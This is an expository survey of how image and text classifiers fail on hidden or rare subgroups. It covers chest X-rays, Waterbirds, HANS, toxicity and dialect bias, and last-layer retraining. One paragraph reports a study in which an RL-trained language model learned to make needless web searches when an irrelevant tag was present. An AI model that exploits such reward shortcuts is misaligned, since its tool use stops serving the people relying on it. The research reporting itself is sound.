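A medical label often covers conditions that look quite different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and subsolid tumours, which can be in the centre of the lung or near its edge. If a dataset has only the broad label, a classifier can fail on one of these subsets without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

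Researchers can check in three ways whether an image classifier fails on subclasses that its labels leave out. Experts can list the missing subclasses and label the test images with them. They can also look through the model's mistakes for something the images have in common. Or a program can cluster the images without any labels, so that researchers can compare error rates between clusters.

One of their examples is collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, and about 80% of the collapsed-lung images in the test set showed one. A classifier had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A detector would be most useful for patients without a drain, since the others are already receiving treatment.

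In this case the label causes the attribute, because doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse. The comparison shows that the classifier does much worse on the rarer subset, but it doesn't show that the drain is the reason, since untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. A more direct test would be to digitally remove the drain from an image and check whether the classifier's score falls.

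Skin-lesion photographs are a milder case. In the ISIC collection, coloured patches appear next to some benign lesions but no malignant ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which ERM had an AUC of 0.957 on all images and 0.922 on those without patches. Group DRO reached 0.923 on the images without patches, so learning to use the patches may have lowered ERM's AUC on them very little.

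Networks do use the patches, though. Garg and colleagues built a network that sends easy and difficult examples down different branches. One branch received 99.7% of the images of benign lesions with patches, and heatmaps for a few of its images highlighted the patch instead of the lesion. A model can therefore rely on a spurious attribute and still do well when the attribute is absent, if the model has also learned the core feature.

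*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subsets, and that the important subsets don't always match the information developers have. Checking accuracy by recorded attributes such as age or sex can also miss differences in how the image was made, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Clustering a network's internal representations may not find these differences either, because training tends to make the network discard them.

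Missing groups are a problem for group DRO as well. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that whenever the data is divided into two or more groups, at least one group is risky to leave out. Without it, either the ERM model already minimizes the group DRO objective, or some model that minimizes the objective does worse than ERM on the missing group. This doesn't mean that leaving out a group always harms it.

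### New places and swapped backgrounds

Camera traps are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, so all the pictures from one location have nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery and colleagues took pictures from 20 locations, trained classifiers on some of the locations, and tested them on new pictures from both familiar and unfamiliar ones. The error rate was more than twice as high at the unfamiliar locations.

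The background is a likely cause, but lighting, camera angle and the mix of species also differ between locations. The classifiers had no training pictures from the unfamiliar locations, so the result provides little evidence about rare groups in the training data.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was lower when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Traces of the cutting and pasting can't explain this difference, because both versions contain them. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the images. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

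This is direct evidence that networks use the background. It does not show whether they do so because the background adds information the object lacks or because they learned the background first.

### Commercial face analysis

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin type. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

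A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), tested newer versions of the same programs. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

The improvement shows that the photographs contained enough information for the programs to do much better. But the companies' training data were not public, so neither audit could establish why the programs had failed. Darker-skinned women may have been rare in the data, which would be consistent with two public face benchmarks of the time, where about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. If they were rare, errors on them could have been more common because the group had little weight in the average loss or because the programs overfit its few examples. The programs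 may also have relied on a feature such as hairstyle or make-up, whose relationship to gender differs between groups.

### Eight training images per minority group

Researchers who control the training data can separate these explanations better. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways to correct models that rely on spurious attributes. Before any correction, they trained a network with ERM on each of nine small training sets, built from five sources:

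- **Squares:** Artificial images of a small square. The label is whether the square is dark or bright, and the attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** The label is whether the person is smiling. The researchers added a watermark to every photograph and used its opacity as the attribute.
- **CelebA Blond:** The usual task, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute.
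- **Camelyon17:** Microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The attribute is the hospital, since images from one are pink and images from the other are more purple.
- **Follicles:** Microscope images of ovarian follicles at an early or a growing stage. The attribute is the follicle's size, which goes with the stage naturally.

The experiments on the first four sources used 800 training images in each of two versions. In the symmetric version, the attribute agrees with the label for 98% of the images in each class, leaving two minority groups of eight images each. In the one-sided version, the attribute is split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other, leaving one minority group of eight images.

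The networks were ResNet-18s that started from random weights. Delzer and Bender trained each for up to 300 epochs and kept the version with the highest average accuracy on validation data. The results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Version | Worst group, training | Mean of the groups, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | symmetric | 100.0 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| | one-sided | 100.0 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
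| CelebA Smiling | symmetric | 12.5 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| | one-sided | 100.0 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| CelebA Blond | symmetric | 100.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |
| | one-sided | 100.0 | 76.2 | 40.6 |
| Camelyon17 | symmetric | 100.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| | one-sided | 100.0 | 75.4 | 42.1 |
| Follicles | natural | 49.4 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

Seven of the nine networks fit every training image, including all the exceptions, but got only 1.0% to 42.1% of the worst group right on new images. These networks clearly overfit. They also picked up a confounded pattern, since a network that had learned nothing useful about the group would get about half of it right. Plots of the networks' decisions on Squares confirm the confounding. In the symmetric version, the prediction depends almost entirely on background brightness.

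In the one-sided version of Squares, the background alone could classify only 74% of the training images correctly. To do better, the network had to use the brightness of the square, and it did. On new images, its accuracy in the three larger groups averaged about 87%, but it misclassified 88% of bright squares on dark backgrounds, the group with eight training images. So a network can learn the core feature, use it for most of the data and still ignore it where the attribute nearly always predicts the label.

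In Follicles, by contrast, the worst group's accuracy was about the same in training and on new images, so overfitting can't be the main problem. The smallest group had 93 training images, and the network didn't fit all the exceptions. The network's size rule or the group's low weight is a more likely cause. However, the test set has only about 150 images, so the worst group's test accuracy is imprecise.

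Delzer and Bender's attempts to correct the problem fit this diagnosis. When they retrained the last layer on a balanced selection of the training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8% on Follicles. It rose only from 1.8% to 4.8% on symmetric Squares, where the network had already fit those images and so had almost no loss left to reduce.

Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network was 99.0% accurate on validation data and 55.3% accurate on a test set with groups of equal size. In the validation data, as in the training data, the label could be predicted from the hospital for 98% of images, so a rule that used only the hospital's colours would have scored 98%. Each minority group had two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

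### Simple attributes and accidental ones

Worst-group accuracy was between 1.0% and 12.0% when the attribute was background brightness or watermark opacity, and about 40% when it was gender. Delzer and Bender attribute this to simplicity bias. A network can detect a watermark from a small patch of pixels, but it has to combine several cues, such as facial hair, make-up and chin shape, to recognize gender.

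The two CelebA tasks are the closest comparison because they use the same collection of photographs and the same group sizes, but they differ in both label and attribute. Hair colour usually covers a large part of the picture, while a smile changes only a small part, so the hair task may have an easier core feature. The colour of the tissue images is also a simple attribute, and worst-group accuracy on those images was 9.2% in one version and 42.1% in the other. Only one network was trained on each training set, so some of these differences could be due to chance. A better test would keep the label the same, change only the attribute and repeat the training several times.

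Small datasets can also contain unplanned patterns. To find groups without labels, Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. On Camelyon17, the method picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture. By chance, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. On CelebA Blond, the method grouped photographs by background colour instead of gender. A network may rely on such accidental attributes too, and measuring accuracy on the planned groups would not reveal this.

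### Training on part of the data

Developers sometimes save computing time by training on a selected part of a dataset, called a coreset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied how this selection affects rare groups. They used ten datasets, eight of them with images, and networks pretrained on a large general dataset.

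One way to select examples is by difficulty. The researchers trained a network on all the data and measured each example's difficulty by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label. They then kept the hardest examples, the easiest or a random selection, balancing the classes as far as possible. The table gives worst-group test accuracy after training on 40% of the data.

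| Dataset | Random | Easiest | Hardest | Random, with groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars | 44.8% | 15.6% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| UrbanCars (accompanying objects) | 52.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% | 71.1% |

On most of the image datasets, keeping the easiest examples hurt the worst group, because in most of them the attribute agrees with the label. The researchers measured this association by dividing the attribute's share within a class by its share in the whole selection. With two balanced classes, this ratio is 1 if there is no association and 2 if there are no exceptions. For 10% of the UrbanCars data with accompanying objects, it was 1.92 for a random selection, 1.54 for the hardest examples and 2.0 for the easiest, which therefore included practically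 no exceptions.

CelebA showed the opposite result. One possible reason is that many of its hardest photographs have wrong or doubtful hair labels, since mislabelled examples tend to get high difficulty scores. Some selections in the study also lowered average accuracy by more than 10 points, so a poor result for the worst group doesn't always mean the network relied more on the attribute.

Changing the selection changes both the groups' shares and the examples within each group. To separate these effects, Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the same number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. On small selections from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, training on the hardest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on random ones. Equal group sizes are therefore not enough if the examples are too unusual for the network to learn a general rule from them. Without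 this balancing, leaving out the hardest 3% of examples improved worst-group accuracy in several of the smallest selections.

Training on random selections of the images provides evidence about overfitting. As the selections got smaller, average accuracy on Waterbirds stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random selection keeps the groups' proportions roughly the same, so the main change is that there are fewer exceptions. The researchers also kept the number of training steps constant, so the network saw each remaining image more often and had more chances to memorize it.

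### The gap in current models

Pretrained networks still have large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that had first learned from ImageNet, and averaged three runs of ERM on each dataset:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 88.6% | 41.7% | 46.9 |
| CelebA | 95.0% | 57.6% | 37.4 |
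| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds is higher than in the 2019 experiments with standard settings, but the training settings differ, so this may not reflect progress. The low average accuracy on Waterbirds may be partly due to how the researchers weighted the groups.

The gap is largest on CheXpert, a collection of real X-rays with no deliberately inserted misleading pattern. It contains diseases that are rare, especially in some demographic groups. Retraining only the last layer with balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6% and lowered average accuracy to 79.3%. This retraining used no information about the demographic groups, so the rare class's small weight in the average training loss probably explains much of the original gap. The improvement also suggests that the network had already learned features that could identify many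 of the cases it missed.

ResNet-50 is an old and fairly small design, so these numbers can't be applied to the large vision-language models now in use. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests such models, but its results don't settle the size of the gap either. The researchers collected the test images around misleading patterns, so the error rates are likely higher than on ordinary photographs.

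## Evidence from text classifiers

Removing a misleading word from a sentence is easier than removing a misleading background from a photograph, so text is useful for testing what a classifier relies on. A researcher can replace one word, keep the meaning and check whether the prediction changes.

### Clues left by crowd workers

MultiNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build them, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence (the premise) and asked for three new ones (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that this procedure leaves clues to the label in the hypothesis itself.

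Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, an entailment by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal", and a neutral sentence by adding a reason or purpose. They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, since SNLI's guidelines paired an example about two dogs running through a field with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. Each worker knew the label before writing the sentence, so the label causes the attribute, as it does when doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung.

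To measure how much these habits reveal, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise.

| Test set | Always guessing the most common label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Negation explains only a small part of the classifier's success. In the MultiNLI training data, 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all hypotheses contain such a word. A rule that predicts "contradiction" for hypotheses with a negation word and "entailment" for the rest would be right 38% of the time. The usual MultiNLI groups depend on negation alone, so they miss most of the clues.

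Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that used both sentences classified 87.6% of the easy MultiNLI examples correctly and 64.1% of the hard ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition, so the best model must have learned more than that classifier did. Some of the 23.5-point difference may arise because the hard examples are harder to understand, rather than because the model relied on the clues.

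Deleting the easy examples from the training set doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in entailed and neutral sentences and becomes a clue to those labels.

Other datasets have similar problems. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. But a hypothesis-only model may also nearly match a full one because the examples are too difficult for the full model to make much use of the premise, rather than because the data is full of clues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) gives this explanation for the language model RoBERTa's scores on the two hardest rounds of a new dataset, which were about 43% with the premise and about 42% without it.

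### Word overlap and HANS

Some clues depend on both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn that a hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect this shortcut. One of its sentence pairs is:

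- **Premise:** The doctor was paid by the actor.
- **Hypothesis:** The doctor paid the actor.

A hypothesis can reuse a premise's words without following from it. HANS tests three versions of the shortcut that ignores this: accepting any hypothesis made of the premise's words, any run of consecutive words from the premise, or any complete grammatical unit within it. For each version, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all.

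They trained four models on MultiNLI. The HANS figures below are averages over the three versions of the shortcut.

| Model | How it represents a sentence | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | words without their order | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | words in sequence | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN | grammatical tree | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | pretrained transformer | 84% | 97% | 12% |

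Random guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns. Untrained workers on Mechanical Turk found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was almost the same whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%). The difficulty of the sentences therefore can't explain why the models' accuracy differs so much between the two cases.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the word-overlap shortcut. The training set has 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The contradicting examples make up about one in 1,500 of the whole training set. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can classify them correctly with a second shortcut.

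McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. So BERT could learn the distinction without doing worse on ordinary examples. The result doesn't show whether BERT had memorized the 261 exceptions in the original training set or never fitted them.

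The extra examples could also introduce new shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers included passive sentences where the hypothesis follows but left out those where it doesn't. BERT then got 0% of the omitted kind right. When they did the reverse, it again got 0% of the omitted kind right, apparently because it had learned to give every passive sentence the same label.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

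In toxicity detection, the misleading word is often the name of a group of people. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes a test of Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Names of groups appeared disproportionately often in the toxic training comments, partly because people had used "gay" as an insult.

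A made-up example shows how such an association leads to false alarms. Suppose 30% of the comments with an identity term are toxic, compared with 10% of the others. If the term is independent of the other evidence given the label, its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by $(0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9)$, or about 3.9. A comment to which the model would otherwise assign a 30% probability of toxicity then gets 62%. This lowers the average loss, but the model wrongly flags more harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

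CivilComments has annotations for eight identities, including male and female. Combining these with the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on about 269,000 of these comments with ERM. Over three runs, the model averaged 92.6% accuracy on all test comments and 59.0% on the worst group.

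### A rare dialect or a confounded word

A classifier can fail on a dialect because its training data contains too little of that dialect, as in the user-retention study, where African-American English tweets were a minority. Rarity alone causes all kinds of mistakes with unfamiliar words and grammar, whereas a word confounded with a label mainly causes mistakes toward that label.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two existing collections of tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that looks for words typical of African American English (AAE) or of white-aligned English. The last two columns show how often the classifier gave the stated label to tweets that annotators had labeled differently.

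| Training data | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly "offensive" or "abusive" | Wrongly "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The classifiers tended to wrongly flag AAE tweets as offensive and to miss offensive white-aligned ones. These opposite errors fit confounding better than unfamiliarity with AAE. In the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. It misclassified 5.7% of AAE tweets overall but flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive ones, which is possible only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. Measuring accuracy for each combination of dialect and label therefore reveals a problem that measuring it by dialect alone would hide.

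The way tweets were selected may have contributed to the association. The smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a list of hate speech, and communities sometimes reclaim such terms for friendly use. Single words can also have a large effect on toxicity scores. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave an AAE equivalent a score of 95%.

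The labels may also be wrong. Sap and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether tweets could seem offensive to anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text, 33.1% when they were also told the likely dialect and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. A classifier that fits biased labels perfectly will reproduce the bias, so reducing the loss in every group can't fix it. A test set with the same kind of labels will also count some of the classifier's mistakes as correct.

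The experiment has limits. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The dialect program also depends on characteristic words, so it can't fully separate a dialect from its vocabulary. But the effect doesn't depend only on that program. In a separate collection where authors had reported their own race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors offensive.

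A classifier can also perform better for some groups of authors than others when no misleading word is known. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, classified blog posts by topic and compared four groups of authors, defined by gender and age. With ERM, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed by 0.11 between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. Group DRO reduced the difference to 0.08. Older authors tend to be rare in web data, and the groups may also write about the same topic in different ways, so these figures alone don't identify the cause.

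### Finding shortcuts and testing them by editing

The tests so far began with someone suspecting a particular pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava use a large language model to propose patterns instead, and then check whether a trained classifier relies on them:

1. The language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels. It describes surface patterns and writes each one as a short computer expression that is true or false for any input.
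2. A program tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, first on one part of the data and then on another. It discards patterns that don't pass both times, along with near-duplicates.
3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. If the classifier doesn't predict that label unusually often there, the pattern is dropped from further testing.
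4. For the remaining patterns, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the label.
5. If these edits reliably lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the researchers conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

The procedure selected ten patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. Among them, three kinds of word overlap were associated with entailment, negation in the hypothesis with contradiction, and hypothesis length with the neutral label. The editing test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs.

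The tenth pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, but neither network passed the test for relying on it. A strong association in the data therefore does not establish that a trained model uses it.

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews labeled positive or negative. They found words strongly associated with each label, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed the editing test. They argue that this is the right result, since words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. This result may also be easy to get, because if an edit replaces "wonderful" with another positive word, the prediction should stay the same even in a model that judges reviews one word at a time.

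Edits can also change more than the target pattern. When several confirmed patterns appeared in the same example, the language model usually removed them together, so the measured effect could be larger than that of any one pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The method also can't find patterns that are hard to write as a simple expression, such as a topic or a style.

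### Using the patterns to correct the models

A computer can check every pattern, so the patterns can replace hand-made group labels. On CivilComments, the procedure again selected ten patterns. Six contained identity terms and together covered six of the eight annotated identities, all except male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained the model's last layer on those groups.

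The most successful correction for BERT on MultiNLI was a version of "product of experts", which trains the network alongside a small model that sees only the shortcut patterns. Training combines the two models' predictions, so learning what the small model already predicts does less to reduce the loss. This version also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

| | BERT, ERM | BERT, corrected | RoBERTa, ERM | RoBERTa, corrected |
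|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, accuracy | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 59.0% | 71.8% | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The CivilComments results are close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0% for BERT. With groups based on the ten single words most associated with the labels, BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, although those words were all insults, with no identity terms. Filtering the single words with the same statistical tests raised worst-group accuracy to 68.2%.

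The ranking changed with the correction method. With product of experts, the single-word groups outperformed UNMASK's groups, 69.3% to 66.0%. For all eight identities, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Reducing reliance on identity terms can therefore replace false alarms with missed abuse, and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show which error has become more common.

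Correcting known shortcuts also didn't make the networks good at inference in general. After ordinary product-of-experts training, both networks still scored between 23% and 32% on the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

Several of the patterns in UNMASK came from crowd workers' habits, but some misleading associations come from the world that the text describes. The 2026 study by Grunenwald and colleagues that compared ERM with invariant risk minimization (IRM) also covered biographies labelled with a profession. For each of ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, they selected training examples in which gender matched the more typical profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. They completely reversed the association at test time.

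| Profession pairs | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar in meaning | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five least similar in meaning | 58.4% | 85.3% |

ERM's accuracy was 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals, compared with 74.9% for DJs and paralegals. The log-odds calculation for shape and background would predict this difference, because gender adds more information and gets more weight when the professions are hard to tell apart by what the biographies describe. The pairs differ in other ways too, and Grunenwald and colleagues say that similarity doesn't fully explain the results.

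In a test with film reviews, they inserted actors' names into a small share of the training reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested three versions of each new review that differed only in the added name. One had no added name, one had the name that matched the review's sentiment, and one had the name that didn't.

| Version of the review | ERM | IRM with a strong penalty |
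|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The review is otherwise the same, so the name must cause the difference. The names may be less neutral than an invented marker because they may already carry associations from the language model's earlier training. IRM reduced the effect of the names but lost 4.3 points on the original reviews. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was slightly higher than with ERM, but the names' effect fell only modestly.

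### Whether stronger pretraining closes the gaps

RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but had longer pretraining on more text. On HANS, its accuracy under ERM was 22 points higher than BERT's. Half of the HANS examples contradict the shortcut, so RoBERTa must have got at least 49% of those right. RoBERTa still scored far below the 97% that linguists achieved on a sample of HANS. On the worst CivilComments group, RoBERTa was 3.3 points less accurate than BERT.

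One explanation for the difference is that better pretraining helps a model recover the core feature when the text makes it clear. Grammar determines who paid whom, so a model that can parse grammar can rely less on word overlap. Whether a comment is toxic is often a matter of judgement, and an identity term can still help predict the label even when the model processes the text well. LaBonte and colleagues similarly found that larger networks did better on MultiNLI and sometimes did worse on CivilComments.

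This comparison involves two older networks of similar size, so it can't show how much today's far larger language models rely on the same clues. A model that is only prompted to classify sentences hasn't been trained to minimize average loss on that dataset's labels, although its pretraining data may have contained similar patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava prompted six language models to judge sentence pairs on which people often disagree, and used the results to choose a model to check their edits. The one they chose, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the human majority on 80.3% of 1,350 pairs. A prompted model can therefore do the task reasonably well on difficult examples, but this average doesn't show which examples it gets wrong.

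Fine-tuning can also introduce new clues to the label. In RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava found that labels were associated with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. For RewardBench2 they examined only the data, so a reward model may or may not use those patterns.

### Choosing a tool by an irrelevant cue

A related failure occurs in reinforcement learning, where a language model tries out actions and training favours those that lead to a reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and let it search the web or run code. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index reference on every factual question. After training, the model made 40.1 web searches per 100 grade-school mathematics problems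 with the tag, compared with 0.9 per 100 without it. Training did not minimize average loss over labelled examples, because no example specified the correct tool. The model was rewarded only for a correct final answer, so an unnecessary search was not penalized if the answer was right, and the model learned from sequences of actions it had chosen itself. Similar tags on the mathematics problems caused little unnecessary use of code, perhaps because the model barely improved at mathematics during training. Penalizing each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches. These results come from one model and one training run per tag, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

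## Experiments that separate the loss, the data and the learned features

A network may misclassify waterbirds on land because it never learned to recognize the birds, or because it recognizes them but gives the background more weight. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases, so to find the cause, researchers change one part of training and keep as much of the rest fixed as they can.

### Retraining only the last layer

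Most classifiers have two parts. The first turns the input into a list of numbers called features, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. The last layer then computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the features of ERM networks and replaced only the last layer's weights:

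1. They trained a network with ERM on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. They discarded its last layer and computed the features of validation examples, which the network had not trained on.
3. They subsampled these examples until all groups were the same size, and fitted a new last layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. They did this for ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

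For Waterbirds, the new layer needed only about 500 images. The results, in per cent, with published group DRO figures for comparison:

| Dataset | ERM: worst group | Retrained: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | ERM: average | Retrained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
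| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The features stayed the same, so most of the original failure on the two image datasets must have come from how the last layer weighted them. On the text datasets, at least a quarter of the worst group was still misclassified.

However, the new layer also had balanced data that ERM never used. A control network, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned in full on the balanced validation images alone, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, only about 4 points less than last-layer retraining. A small balanced dataset therefore helps a lot even without the unbalanced training set.

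Removing the background from test images gives more direct evidence about the features a network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worse class, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
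| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network trained on no exceptions recognized the birds well once the background was removed. A network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the land behind it contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird" even though it recognized the bird.

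They then reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when the images included birds and 93.1% when they showed only backgrounds. The bird reduced this network's accuracy about as much as the background reduced that of the others. This is evidence that the Waterbirds failure doesn't occur only because backgrounds are easier to learn than birds.

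### When the core feature is missing

The Waterbirds networks had learned a lot about birds from ImageNet before the experiment began. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much this mattered by retraining the last layer on three kinds of features:

| Where the network learned its features | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
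| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Without pretraining, the 4,795 Waterbirds images were too few for the network to learn good features, and no choice of last-layer weights could make up for that. CelebA has 34 times as many images, and training on them alone was nearly enough to learn good features.

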